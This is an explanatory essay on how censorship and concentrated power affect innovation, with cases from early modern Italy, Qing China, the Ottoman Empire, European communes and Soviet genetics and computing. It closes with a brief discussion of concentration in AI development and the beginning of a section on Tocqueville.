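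The 43% figure also depends on the unit of counting. If Blasutto and de la Croix had counted publications in tens, the two logarithms would have been about 1.9 and 3.7, and the same loss would have appeared as an increase of about 95%. The Stockholm School of Economics, where Blasutto works, misread the figure as a "43% decrease in scholarly publication" in its news item *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*.

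About half of the effect comes from the shift to conformist work, and the rest comes from the change in the quality of each kind of book. Non-conformist books became worse because authors had fewer of them to learn from, while conformist books improved because there were more of them. Measured separately, the shift accounts for a loss of 1.50 on the logarithmic scale and the change in quality for a loss of 1.24. These add up to more than the total loss of 1.82 because they overlap. Once non-conformist books are worse, less is lost when a printer gives them up. Blasutto and de la Croix divided the overlap in proportion to the two separate losses, which gives about half each.

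In the main version of the model, printers choose conformist books because the non-conformist drafts they see have become worse, and nobody changes subject out of fear. This makes the result more troubling, since censors could redirect a country's talent just by making some books hard to find, without threatening anyone. Blasutto and de la Croix also tested a version in which authors and printers censor themselves to stay safe. Across all their alternative versions and samples, the increase in average log publications ranges from 27% to 59%.

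### Bans and printing cities

Evidence on printing requires fewer assumptions. Becker and colleagues matched the banned authors with a catalogue of books printed in Europe up to 1650. They compared the change in how often cities printed an author after a ban with the change for authors who were not banned. If printing of banned authors fell by three percentage points and printing of the others fell by one, they would attribute two points to the ban. This guards against mistaking a general slump in printing for an effect of censorship.

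The Paris list of 1544 reduced the chance that a city within 500 km printed a given banned author in a given decade by 1.5 percentage points, from a starting level of 6.6%, which is a fall of 23% (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert 2023). By the same calculation, the Venetian list of 1549 reduced printing of banned authors by about 25% and the Parma list of 1580 by about 23%. For the Roman Index of 1559 the fall is about a third, but from a very low level, and the statistical evidence is weak. An earlier draft of the study described the fall after the Paris list as about two-thirds because it gave the starting level as 2.3%, which the 2023 draft corrected.

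In the 2021 version, the effect of the Venetian list was more than twice as large inside Venice's own territory as outside it. A causal effect of about a quarter is substantial, but it means that printers still produced most of what they would have printed without the bans.

Becker and colleagues also studied where famous people lived, but this evidence is weaker. European towns that printed more forbidden books attracted more famous people in the following decade, especially academics. Doubling a town's output of forbidden books was associated with about 3% more famous arrivals. In *The unintended consequences of censorship*, written for general readers, Becker, Pino and Vidal Robert (2022) describe this as the Church losing creative people to places that resisted it. But the study compares towns and cannot show that censorship made anyone move. A good university or a tolerant council might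 have attracted both famous scholars and printers willing to publish forbidden books. Testing whether thinkers escape to rival states requires evidence from those states.

### Poverty, plague and patronage

Italy also became poorer. Trade moved to Atlantic ports, and income per person fell about 20% from its early fifteenth-century level. Blasutto and de la Croix estimate that if income had held steady, average log publications in 1680–1749 would have been 12% higher, about a quarter of the effect of censorship. They reach a similar conclusion about plague and war. Scholars died younger in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, but by 1680–1749, when their output was lowest, they were living as long as before.

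In the main model, income affects scholarship only by changing how many books people can buy. A poorer country can also pay for fewer professors, and its ambitious young people may have to choose better-paid work over scholarship. The model leaves these effects out, so economic decline may have done well over a quarter as much harm to scholarship as censorship did.

Blasutto and de la Croix tested their model on Great Britain by setting censorship to zero and starting from a lower stock of knowledge. The model reproduced Britain's rise fairly well, though they had not used British figures to estimate it. But zero is too low, because other European states also controlled their presses, though usually less strictly than Rome. The figures for Spain and Portugal, where the Inquisition was strong, support their case better. Median publications there fell from 47 to 6 over the same period, although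 those countries differed from Britain in much more than censorship.

The Church also supported a great deal of scholarship. Clergy encouraged Copernicus, and the Jesuits' university in Rome had 173 published scholars in the sample, of whom the Church censored only ten. The estimate is consistent with this support because it compares the real Church with an imaginary one that kept its universities and banned nothing. It therefore can't be used to judge whether Italian scholars would have been better off without the Church.

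Patronage may also have drawn scholars to approved work, which could pay well. The University of Oregon's online exhibition *Catholic Reformation* gives the example of Christophe Plantin, an Antwerp printer who published more than forty editions of a single authorised prayer book. A mathematician who took up canon law may have been avoiding the censor or accepting a better job, but the model attributes his move to censorship in either case. If rewards caused many of these moves, lifting the bans would have restored less non-conformist work than the model predicts.

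## China, the Ottoman Empire and the divided states of Europe

After his trial, Galileo finished one more major book, *Two New Sciences*, but could not publish it in Italy. A printer in the Dutch city of Leiden, where the Inquisition had no power, published it in 1638. Episodes like this support a well-known explanation of Europe's scientific rise, its *political fragmentation*. Because Europe was divided among independent states, someone banned in one could move to another or send a manuscript there. China and the Ottoman Empire each had a single ruler whose ban, on this view, could reach everyone.

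### From Hume to Scheidel

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences* (1742), thought that nothing favoured learning more than a group of neighbouring independent states that traded with one another. He stressed "the stop, which such limited territories give both to power and to authority", where power means what a ruler can force people to do. Hume argued that the ruler of a large country can oppress one province while the rest hardly notice, and that discontented provinces are afraid to rebel because none knows what the others intend. In a small state, everyone hears of an injustice immediately.

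Hume thought rival nations were too jealous to accept one another's theories easily, and that this limited authority, the hold that a reputation has over people's minds. The French embraced Descartes's philosophy, but other nations found its weak points. Foreigners tested Newton's theory most severely. In China, the teaching of Confucius spread throughout the empire, and nobody had the courage to dispute it.

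The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in *A Culture of Growth* (2016), explained why European rulers failed to act together against thinkers whom many of them disliked. A ruler could gain prestige, and sometimes useful skills, by sheltering a scholar whom a rival had driven out. Thomas Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* in Paris, and John Locke and Pierre Bayle both found refuge in the Dutch Republic. Mokyr also saw that division into small states was not enough by itself, because a scholar needs readers and a single German principality had few. European scholars shared Latin and wrote to one another across borders, in a network they called the Republic of Letters, so an author sheltered in one small state could still reach readers across Europe.

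Walter Scheidel, a historian of Rome, asked in *Escape from Rome* (2019) why Europe stayed divided. At its height the Roman Empire ruled roughly four-fifths of Europe's people, and no later state held anything like that share for long. Scheidel concluded that none of the rulers who might have rebuilt such an empire, from Charlemagne to Napoleon, had much chance. China's empire kept re-forming after it broke up. He attributed this partly to the threat from mounted nomads in the grasslands on its northern border, which favoured large states. In his view Europe's lasting division made modern growth possible, because it left room for competing states, parliaments, merchants and scholars.

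Together these writers supply an argument with five steps:

1. Important new ideas often offend people in power.
2. A ruler who governs a whole region can close every press and every official post to such an idea.
3. Where several states share the region, only their rulers acting together can stop it, and each may gain by refusing to join in.
4. The idea therefore survives somewhere, and trade and a common language carry it back to the places that banned it.
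5. States that use the idea grow richer or stronger, so their rivals copy it or fall behind.

An idea is much less likely to be banned everywhere when rulers decide separately. Suppose any ruler has an 80% chance of banning a certain idea. In a unified empire, the chance of a complete ban is then 80%. If ten rulers decide independently, the chance that all ten ban it is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. But if five of the ten follow the same Church's ruling, there are only six separate decisions, and the chance of a complete ban rises to about 26%.

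In this example, the idea is legal for a fifth of the region's people on average, whether one ruler decides or ten do. Fragmentation makes the idea less likely to disappear, but it also makes it less likely that everyone is allowed to use it at once. A unified empire can adopt the idea everywhere immediately if its ruler likes it. Fragmentation helps only if the idea later spreads from the states that allowed it to those that did not.

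### The Qing persecution of writers

In Qing China, one ruler could punish writers across a very large country. The Manchus, a people from beyond the north-eastern frontier, took power in 1644. They needed Chinese officials, who had won their posts through extremely competitive examinations, to run the country, but distrusted them. The emperors punished these officials for what they wrote, or for what the court suspected them of thinking, in cases that historians call literary inquisitions. Koyama and Xue (2015), in *The Literary Inquisition*, describe these cases as the first systematic, large-scale persecution of examination graduates in Chinese history.

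The verdicts were unpredictable. *Autocratic Rule and Social Capital* (Xue and Koyama, 2019) mentions a man who wrote a verse asking why the clear wind was turning the pages of his book when it could not read. "Clear" and "Qing" are the same Chinese character, so the authorities persecuted him for mocking the rulers as uncivilised. Another man wrote negatively of the "clear wind" and praised the "bright moon", possibly meaning the previous dynasty, the Ming, whose name means "bright". He escaped because the emperor changed his mind at the last moment. The emperor decided every case, and nobody could overrule him. This was not unique to the Qing. ChinaTalk's *Autocracy and Stagnation*, an interview with the economist Yasheng Huang, describes the earlier Wanli emperor as plagued by troublesome ministers but facing "no other power centers".

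These whims help researchers because they made it partly a matter of chance where and when cases occurred. Koyama and Xue matched 88 cases between 1660 and 1840 with records of 1,898 successful examination candidates, then compared the change in each victim's home area with the change in similar areas that had no case. After a case, the number of officials recruited through the examinations from the victim's province fell by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations per decade (a standard deviation measures how much the number usually varies). In his prefecture, a smaller district, it fell by 0.27 standard deviations.

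The harm may have lasted. Graduates often ran local schools when they were not in office, so fewer candidates meant fewer teachers. In the 1982 census, people aged 80 or more from affected prefectures were 2.25 to 4 percentage points less likely to be able to read. Koyama and Xue also express this as a 69% higher probability of being illiterate, but the figure probably refers to odds. Their later paper estimates that only about 15% of people could read in the early twentieth century, and an illiteracy rate of about 85% cannot rise by 69%.

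That later paper, which according to Koyama and Xue supersedes the first, puts more weight on trust between neighbours. It covers 86 cases and follows prefectures decade by decade from 1700 to 1830. After a prefecture's first case, its number of local charities fell by an average of 38% relative to prefectures without a case, and the gap widened for four decades. Among people who grew up early in the twentieth century, literacy was about five points lower in the affected prefectures. The effect was much smaller for those who went to school between the 1930s and the 1960s, when the state ran education centrally, and it returned during the Cultural Revolution, when schools again depended on local effort. This fits the idea that frightened communities lost the habit of cooperating.

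The last inquisition, in 1788, is still separated from the 1982 census by almost two centuries. To rule out other causes, Xue and Koyama used a prefecture's distance from the old Manchu capital to predict persecution, reasoning that Manchus knew less about distant Chinese and so distrusted them more. But climate, crops and access to foreign trade also vary with distance from Manchuria, and any of these could affect schooling. Xue (2026) still lists the study as a working paper in her CV.

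Neither paper measures inventions or scientific books. Koyama and Xue acknowledge that people who avoided the examinations may have become merchants instead. Some of them may have been more inventive in trade than in office. On the other hand, comparing prefectures can reveal only the extra harm in places that had a case. If every writer in China became equally cautious, the method would find no effect. The studies could therefore miss the empire-wide damage that a unified state is supposed to cause.

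Earlier dynasties had also ruled most of China but had not routinely searched their officials' writings, so unity does not explain why the persecutions started when they did. The Qing emperors had a stronger motive because they were foreign conquerors who faced armed resistance into the 1680s. Since they had no rivals inside China, their decisions reached further.

### Song inventions and Ming fleets

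The Song dynasty (960–1279) is the most serious counterexample to the claim that a large unified state holds back new ideas. It ruled most of the Chinese population, and its subjects were probably the most inventive people in the world at the time. Bi Sheng made movable type in the 1040s, four centuries before Gutenberg. Sailors began to steer by compass, the army developed gunpowder weapons, and the state issued paper money. Su Song, an official, built a water-driven astronomical clock tower. The Song also made the civil service examinations the main route into government. Later critics blamed those examinations for China's stagnation, but Koyama and Xue remark that China could hardly have led the world in science if its education had always been rigid.

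Song rulers sometimes punished writers. In 1079 the court imprisoned the poet Su Shi over verses that criticised its policies, then banished him. But people kept developing new techniques, perhaps because the court wanted many of them.

Supporters of the fragmentation argument reply that the Song also had powerful enemies to the north, first the Liao and later the Jin. The Song lost northern China to the Jin in 1127. War with these states is a good explanation for the Song's better weapons, but a poor one for movable type or an astronomical clock.

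Between 1405 and 1433, under the Ming dynasty, the admiral Zheng He led seven huge fleets to South-East Asia and India, and some ships went on to Arabia and East Africa. The court then stopped sending fleets, a decision often cited as the prime example of what one ruler can stop. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond contrasted this with Christopher Columbus, who found support in Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down. One court could end the voyages for all of China, whereas an explorer in Europe could seek support elsewhere.

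Many historians now see the end of the fleets as less of a turning point. Edward Dreyer, in *Zheng He* (2007), treats the voyages as displays of power intended to make foreign rulers pay tribute to the emperor. The voyages were very expensive and mostly followed routes that merchants had used for centuries. The court had more urgent needs on its northern frontier, where the Mongols captured an emperor in 1449. Its officials also resented the palace eunuchs, such as Zheng He, who ran the expeditions. Chinese seafaring also continued after the voyages ended. The ban on private overseas trade was older than the voyages, smugglers evaded it on a large scale, and the court relaxed it in 1567.

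Diamond was right that a single decision ended China's fleets, though a single decision had also created them. It is doubtful whether ending them counts as suppression, because the case for paying for more of them was weak.

### Why the Ottomans printed so late

Muslims in the Ottoman Empire printed almost nothing in Arabic script until the 1720s, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. *The political economy of mass printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2012) attributes this to the sultans' interest in keeping their subjects easy to tax. A ruler needs less force to tax subjects who accept him as legitimate. Religious scholars persuaded Ottoman subjects to accept the sultan, and mass printing would have weakened the scholars' hold on learning.

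Suppose a sultan raises 100 in taxes. Collecting them costs him 10 while religious scholars vouch for him, but would cost 30 if people stopped listening to the scholars. Without printing, he keeps 90. Printing would make the country richer, so he could raise 110, but it would destroy the scholars' influence and leave him with 80, so he does not allow it. A European king whose clergy have already lost that influence pays 30 to collect taxes with or without printing. Printing raises what he keeps from 70 to 80, so he allows it.

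Coşgel and colleagues argue that European rulers had stopped relying on the Church in this way more than a century before the press appeared, and that the sultans gave way on printing in the eighteenth century after they had found other sources of legitimacy. They contrast the delay over printing with the Ottomans' quick adoption of new military technology. This also fits the theory, because better guns made the sultan stronger without making his religious scholars less useful.

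The historian Kathryn Schwartz doubts the claim, repeated in many books, that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in the 1480s and Selim I repeated the ban in 1515. Her *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) traces the claim to a rumour that began in early modern Europe. Ottomans took it up in the nineteenth century, and historians made it standard in the twentieth. In a passage quoted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (*Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*, 2023), she concludes that the sources available today do not support a ban. She thinks Europeans already saw the Ottomans as inadequate and wanted a reason why the Ottomans did not print.

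Other facts also suggest that the Ottoman state was not generally hostile to the press. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by the end of the fifteenth century. In 1588 Sultan Murad III allowed European merchants to sell printed books in Arabic script in his empire. When Sultan Ahmed III authorised a Muslim-run press in 1727, his decree listed ten benefits of printing, according to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*.

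The Ottomans may have had less use for printed books. They had many skilled scribes and relatively few readers. Arabic letters change shape depending on their position in a word, so a printer needed far more pieces of type than for Latin script. Readers who admired fine handwriting might well have found printed pages ugly.

Few books were printed after the decree of 1727 made printing legal, which suggests that low demand, more than a ban, had limited printing before then. Ibrahim Müteferrika's new press produced only 17 titles in his lifetime, and Ayalon dates the real beginning of printing in the region to the nineteenth century. This evidence is not decisive, because the decree did not allow religious books, which might have sold best.

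Coşgel and colleagues' argument could also hold without the two disputed bans. A sultan can discourage printing by never giving permission, and people who expect a refusal may never ask. But this would leave very little evidence of suppression, because it is hard to tell whether people aren't printing out of fear or lack of interest. To show that an innovation is missing because someone suppressed it, a historian needs further evidence, such as a petition the ruler refused, a press his officials seized or a trade in smuggled copies. Venetian officials left this kind of evidence when they searched shops for books listed on the Catholic Index.

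More broadly, Schwartz criticizes the question itself in *Book history, print, and the Middle East*. Printing became common in Europe from the early sixteenth century and in the Middle East only in the nineteenth, and historians who took Europe's experience as their model have tended to make printing the main subject of Middle Eastern book history. Whatever caused the delay, Ottoman lands had far fewer presses than the rest of Europe by 1700, and according to Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development*, this was one reason why the parts of Central and Eastern Europe under Ottoman rule fell behind in education. If Schwartz is right, a society can lose a great deal by lacking a technology even when no ruler has banned it.

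### Self-governing cities

Europe had hundreds of cities that gained or lost self-government at different times, so researchers can compare far more cases than they could with empires. The economists Michel Serafinelli and Guido Tabellini used this variation to study where creative people came from. They used an online database that drew heavily on Wikipedia to identify 21,906 people born between the eleventh and nineteenth centuries who became famous in the arts, humanities, science or business. They then matched these people's places of birth and death with records of city government.

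They focused mainly on *communes*, cities with their own councils and a good deal of control over taxes, trade and law. Many arose where a distant overlord was weak or busy elsewhere. In northern Italy, cities gained autonomy while the pope and the emperor fought each other.

After becoming a commune, a city produced about 0.7 more famous people per century than it otherwise would have, an increase of 26% over the average. Births of famous people had not been rising unusually fast beforehand. Communes also attracted talent. A city that was not a commune received about 1.6 famous immigrants per century, and becoming one added about 1.1. Changes in a city's population or in its workers' real wages did not predict how many famous people it produced, which is evidence against the idea that communes did well only because they were rich.

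A rising class of merchants might still have both demanded self-government and paid for art. To address this, Serafinelli and Tabellini made a second estimate. Communes spread through regions in waves, so they predicted whether a city would be a commune from the share of other cities in its region that were communes. This roughly doubled the estimated effect, to 1.4 extra births per century, or 47%. The method assumes that a wave of new communes affected a city's creativity only by changing that city's own government. Trade and ideas from newly free neighbours could also have helped, although they tried to allow for this by controlling for creativity nearby.

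The data have weaknesses that no statistical method can remove. Wikipedia's contributors decide who counts as famous, and many medieval craftsmen left no name. The timing is accurate only to the century. The result also loses statistical significance without data from the eleventh to fourteenth centuries, when many cities became communes.

Communes were not democracies, because merchants, bankers and landowners usually ran them. Power was therefore concentrated inside each city, even though many cities were independent of one another. Communes resembled the oligarchic trade unions that Lipset and his colleagues thought could still help keep a wider society democratic. But Serafinelli and Tabellini measured self-government, and a city could have a good deal of it inside a large kingdom. They also found that famous people moved more readily between cities in the same state, which suggests that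 borders were a hindrance.

### War, tolls and a small number of cases

Borders did worse harm than this. The Thirty Years' War (1618–48), in which many of Europe's states fought over Germany, killed perhaps a fifth or more of the German population. By the end of the fourteenth century, merchants on the Rhine passed about sixty toll stations, each of which raised prices and shrank markets. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (2018), by the economists Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng, argues that China's unity allowed lower taxes and faster population growth in peacetime, because one state did not need several armies to defend it against its neighbours, but also made the country's occasional collapses more severe.

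Small jurisdictions could persecute people too. Koyama and Xue cite research by Noel Johnson and Koyama on seventeenth-century France, where legal fragmentation helped large-scale witch-hunts to continue. A dissenter with money and contacts abroad might escape a local tyrant, but a poor villager accused of witchcraft usually could not, so a strong central court that distrusted such charges protected her better than the chance to cross a border.

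It is also unclear how much fragmentation contributed to Europe's later growth. Europe had been divided for about a thousand years before the scientific revolution, and India was divided for long periods without having an industrial revolution. Mokyr and Scheidel can answer that division was necessary but not sufficient, and Mokyr's account of the Republic of Letters describes one of the other conditions. But each added condition makes the theory harder to test, because there are only a few civilisations to test it on. Europe also differed from China and the Ottoman Empire in its coal, colonies, churches and family customs, so anyone who already knows which region industrialised first can find several differences that seem to explain it.

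Hume began his essay with a warning about this kind of reasoning. A slight bias in a die may not show in a few throws, he wrote, but it will certainly show in a great number. He applied this to scientists, who are so few in any country that chance must play a large part in when and where they appear. The same caution applies to civilisations, which are fewer still.

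## Soviet genetics and computing

Soviet science allows a narrower comparison than one between whole civilisations, because the same state treated different sciences differently. It outlawed genetics, planned a campaign against leading physicists and then dropped it, and spent heavily on computers but still fell behind.

### Lysenko's rise and Vavilov's arrest

In the 1920s the Soviet state supported genetics generously. The botanist Nikolai Vavilov collected seeds in about 50 countries, hoping to breed crops that would end hunger. When the British geneticist William Bateson visited in 1925, Vavilov's network had 400 research stations and around 20,000 workers, according to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*. In 1929 Vavilov became president of the new Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences.

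Joseph Stalin then forced the peasants onto collective farms, food ran short, and officials wanted remedies that worked quickly. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes how Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, offered one. Winter cereals often died in hard frosts, so he proposed chilling the seed and sowing it in spring, a technique he called vernalization. He said it would greatly increase yields. He also believed it changed the plants' heredity, which geneticists already knew was false.

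In 1929 four leading specialists called the technique promising but advised thorough tests. The authorities ignored the advice and in 1931 ordered farms to start using the technique. Geneticists said they needed four or five years to produce a new crop variety, but Lysenko promised one in two or three.

By 1935 vernalization had proved very laborious, and it sometimes did harm because fewer of the treated seeds sprouted. Lysenko blamed enemies, which appealed to Stalin, who was beginning his campaign of terror. Vavilov lost the presidency of the academy that year. The authorities later shot his successor, and Lysenko took the post in 1938. Of the academy's 52 full members, 12 were shot between 1936 and 1938.

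In June 1939 Lysenko and his ally Isai Prezent, a Marxist ideologist, complained to the head of the government that Vavilov's public remarks were anti-Soviet. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in early 1943. At the plant institute he had directed, at least 10 leading researchers were shot or died in prison, 12 survived long terms in prison or exile, and more than 26 lost their jobs. Yet schools and universities kept teaching genetics, and biologists kept criticising Lysenko.

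### The session of August 1948

After the war Lysenko's position looked weaker. Biologists sent the Communist Party's Central Committee many complaints about him, and in April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, the party official who supervised science, criticized him too (Kojevnikov 1996, *President of Stalin's Academy*). Lysenko wrote to Stalin to complain about Zhdanov, and Stalin took Lysenko's side.

Stalin had reasons to do so. Another famine had just killed about 2 million people, and Lysenko promised wheat with branching ears that would yield 15,000 kg per hectare, when ordinary wheat yielded 700 to 800. Stalin also believed, as Lysenko did, that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives.

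About 700 people attended the agricultural academy's session from 31 July to 7 August 1948. Stalin had edited Lysenko's main speech. Only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. At the end, Lysenko announced that the Central Committee had approved his report, so disagreeing with him now meant disagreeing with the party. Three of the eight recanted immediately and four later. The party expelled the eighth, Joseph Rapoport, who could not return to science for about ten years.

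The best available count of the dismissals comes from Vladimir Strunnikov, who headed an official commission on the history of Soviet genetics. Borinskaya and colleagues quote him as reporting that 127 teachers, including 66 professors, lost their jobs in autumn 1948 alone. He put the total dismissed, demoted or removed from leading positions at several thousand. Nobody knows exactly how many geneticists and agronomists were shot in the purges of the 1930s. Officials also destroyed textbooks and the mutant strains that geneticists used in experiments.

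Borinskaya and colleagues describe the effect on Soviet biology as severe and lasting. While scientists abroad discovered the structure of DNA, Soviet biologists had to work with standards and methods that were at least half a century old. But Borinskaya and colleagues do not measure the loss in discoveries or harvests, so this case has no equivalent of the publication counts for Italian scholars. The ban was also incomplete in practice. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a former student of Vavilov, used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust disease, then told the 1948 session that he had followed Lysenko's school.

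Lysenko kept his influence after Stalin died in 1953 by winning over the next leader, Nikita Khrushchev, with new promises of higher yields. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including the heads of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter demanding an end to his dominance. He lost the presidency of the academy but stayed on as Khrushchev's adviser, and lost government support only when the party removed Khrushchev in October 1964. In *Lysenko unemployed*, Gordin dates the ban on genetics from 1948 to 1965 but argues against telling the story as a simple rise and fall. Lysenko's followers kept a good deal of power, and the man who had chaired the 1948 session ran the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978.

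### Why nobody corrected the mistake

Four features of the Soviet system helped a failing theory to survive for so long:

1. *One patron at the top.* Stalin could overrule every scientific body, so Lysenko had to convince only one man, who was not a biologist.
2. *Control of posts and journals.* Within days of the session, the party was replacing the heads of the main biology and farming institutions. The minister of higher education then ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively opposed Lysenko's doctrine.
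3. *Promotion through denunciation.* After Vavilov's arrest, Lysenko took over his Institute of Genetics. Vavilov's plant institute went to Iohann Eichfeld, a former student who had changed sides. Prezent later became head of biology at Moscow University in place of a dean who had criticised Lysenko.
4. *No independent body that could report failure.* Farm workers and researchers who knew that Lysenko's techniques did not work could only write to the authorities that had imposed them.

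Each feature made the others worse. After a poor harvest, the authorities needed people to blame, and the punishments removed people who could have documented the next failure.

The attack on genetics gave Stalin someone to blame for hunger, and it gave Lysenko and his allies their rivals' jobs. The political replacement effect explains little of it, because better wheat would not have endangered Stalin, who wanted it badly. Suppression can therefore serve people in the middle of a hierarchy even when it deprives the ruler of something he wants.

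### The physics meeting that never took place

The 1948 session encouraged physicists at Moscow University to attack their more powerful rivals in the Soviet Academy of Sciences, whom they accused of "idealism", the view that reality depends on the mind. This view contradicted the party's materialist philosophy, and relativity and quantum mechanics were easy targets. A committee held 41 long sessions over three months to prepare a national meeting for 600 people. Its draft resolution condemned several leading physicists, including Lev Landau and Pyotr Kapitza. The meeting was due to open on 21 March 1949, but it never took place.

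The usual explanation is that the atomic bomb saved Soviet physics. In a version that Ludwik Kowalski posted to an online physics forum, the secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, suggested purging both theories. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project, replied that the bomb's design depended on them. Beria told Stalin, who cancelled the meeting. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1995), an American Spectator review of a history by David Holloway, Stalin tells Beria, "Leave them in peace". Kowalski's version is at least third-hand, since it came from a scientist who had heard it from Kurchatov's deputy.

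Kojevnikov searched the party and academy archives and found no document that supports the story. He doubts that anyone could have told Soviet leaders that correct philosophy might harm correct physics. He also points out that Kurchatov had not yet proved he could build a bomb. The records show that on 2 April the minister of higher education proposed 10 May as a new date. The party's propaganda chief recommended a postponement without naming a date, and the Central Committee's secretariat agreed on 9 April. By October an official had filed the plan as cancelled. Kojevnikov suspects a quiet manoeuvre by Sergei Vavilov, president of the Academy of Sciences and the dead geneticist's brother. He also thinks the resolution would have changed who led Soviet physics but not banned a theory.

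These papers explain why nobody rescheduled the meeting, but not why it failed to open on 21 March, nearly two weeks before the first of them. A spoken order could have stopped it and left no trace, especially if the reason was a secret weapon. Kurchatov may also have had more influence than Kojevnikov allows. The physicist Rudolf Peierls wrote in The New York Review of Books that after Hiroshima the authorities told Kurchatov he could have anything he asked for.

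Vizgin (1999), in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, argues that physicists used the bomb effectively to resist ideological pressure throughout the 1940s and 1950s. Kojevnikov's own evidence partly supports this, since the committee's critics left people on the bomb project alone. The project probably protected those who worked on it. It may also have stopped this particular meeting, but the evidence for that is hearsay.

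A science could be saved even if it had no military value. In 1950 Stalin intervened in linguistics, rejecting Nikolai Marr's home-grown, anti-Western doctrine in favour of the traditional theory that linguists used abroad.

### One dictator's error

These different outcomes support the objection that the Lysenko affair shows only that Stalin had foolish ideas about biology. Under the same dictator, linguists got rid of their equivalent of Lysenko and physicists kept their theories, so concentrated power does not always destroy good science. A ruler who understood heredity might have expanded Vavilov's network further.

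Historians disagree about how much depended on Stalin's character. Soyfer (2001) blames Lysenko less than party leaders, who backed whatever suited their ideology. Krementsov (1996) thinks accounts based on Stalin's personality, Marxism and the state of Soviet farming leave out the Cold War, which turned the geneticists' foreign contacts from an asset into a danger.

Khrushchev relaxed much of Stalin's repression but repeated his mistake, supporting Lysenko for about a decade. Lysenko also fooled scientists in freer countries. In Japan, many left-wing scientists admired him, and specialists discussed his ideas seriously until the mid-1950s. But his supporters there had no power to dismiss the geneticists who disagreed with them, so the argument continued and his supporters lost it.

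Even within the Soviet Union, a little independence helped. Sergei Vavilov publicly endorsed Lysenko's doctrine, and in return the party let him carry out the purge of the Academy of Sciences himself. The academy lost fewer people than the universities. In 1956 and 1957, some of its physics institutes set up genetics laboratories, years before the state accepted genetics again. The case is therefore good evidence for the limited claim that concentrated power makes a ruler's mistakes harder to correct without making his scientific judgement worse.

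### Why Soviet computing fell behind

Unlike genetics, computing failed even though the Soviet state wanted it to succeed. Some economists hoped that computers would make central planning work, and the Polish socialist Oskar Lange argued that they could replace the market. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, answers with the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that a planner's main difficulty was gathering local knowledge, which faster calculation would not supply.

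Frey, an economist at Oxford, compares Silicon Valley with Zelenograd, an electronics centre that Khrushchev founded on the edge of Moscow. Engineers in Silicon Valley moved between start-ups that tried many ideas at once, while officials in Moscow directed all the work in Zelenograd. Frey thinks that the Soviet Union had enough talented scientists, but that too few of them could try something officials had not chosen.

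Suppose nobody knows which design will work and each has a 10% chance. A ministry that backs one design succeeds 10% of the time. If twenty firms each try a different one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The advantage disappears when everyone knows what to build, because twenty small budgets may then achieve less than one large one.

Frey also thinks central direction works well for catching up with known technology and badly for inventing what comes next. The Soviet bomb fits his account, since Kurchatov knew that the Americans had succeeded, and he had detailed information from the spy Klaus Fuchs. Sputnik fits less well, because nobody had launched a satellite before.

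Frey's evidence on computing is thin. He contrasts two places without counting the projects in either, and Western export controls and a poorer economy also held Soviet computing back. His example of Japan complicates the political lesson. Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than Americans by 1980, but the country's closely linked companies then struggled with software and the internet. Japan shared the Soviet Union's close coordination, but it was a democracy whose leaders could be removed.

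Suppression played some part in Soviet computing. Borinskaya and colleagues list cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, among the fields that ideologists endangered around 1950. But Zelenograd came later, and its officials were trying to promote computers. Genetics needed the state to stop punishing people who practised it, while computing needed more sources of money and more people free to choose their own projects, neither of which an end to censorship would have supplied. The two problems overlap when the state is the only employer, because if it rejects an engineer's project, even for ordinary reasons, the engineer has nowhere else to take it.

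### Frey's warning about AI

Frey sees the same danger in AI. He argues that China's government increasingly directs licences, credit and contracts to politically reliable companies, and that a few American companies are buying stakes in promising start-ups. He thinks many people are wrong to accept this concentration on the grounds that AI has improved mainly through more computing power and data, which only very large organisations can afford. He argues that real breakthroughs come from exploring the unknown. As evidence, he says that language models grew 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 but still scored only about 5% on ARC, a test of reasoning, while leaner methods scored above 20%.

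That evidence is out of date. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that the model, made by the AI company Anthropic, had scored 97.5% on the first version. Large developers have since overcome the weakness Frey had used to show the limits of scale. But they were competing with one another, so the result does not show that a single national champion would have done as well.

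Frey also argues that language models tend towards the consensus of the texts they learn from. A model trained in 1633, the year of Galileo's trial, would have produced confident claims that the Sun goes round the Earth. The worry is fair for a system that only repeats the prevailing opinion in its sources, but less so for one that can run experiments and learn from the results.

His case for competition is that it leads to more discoveries, but it may also be less safe. If each of twenty independent developers had a 10% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would lose control would also be about 88%.

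## Majorities, small groups and eminent scientists

Stalin could silence geneticists because the party controlled every post in Soviet science. People with little individual power can also silence someone if enough of them act together. Mill got much of his worry about majorities from Alexis de Tocqueville, a French visitor to the United States.

### Tocqueville in America

In 1831 the French government sent Alexis de Tocqueville, a young magistrate, to report on American prisons, and he ended up writing about the whole society. In the first volume of *Democracy in America*, published in 1835, he called it an "impious and detestable maxim" that a people has the right to do anything it likes. He compared a nation to a jury, and did not see why a jury should have more power than the society whose law it applies.

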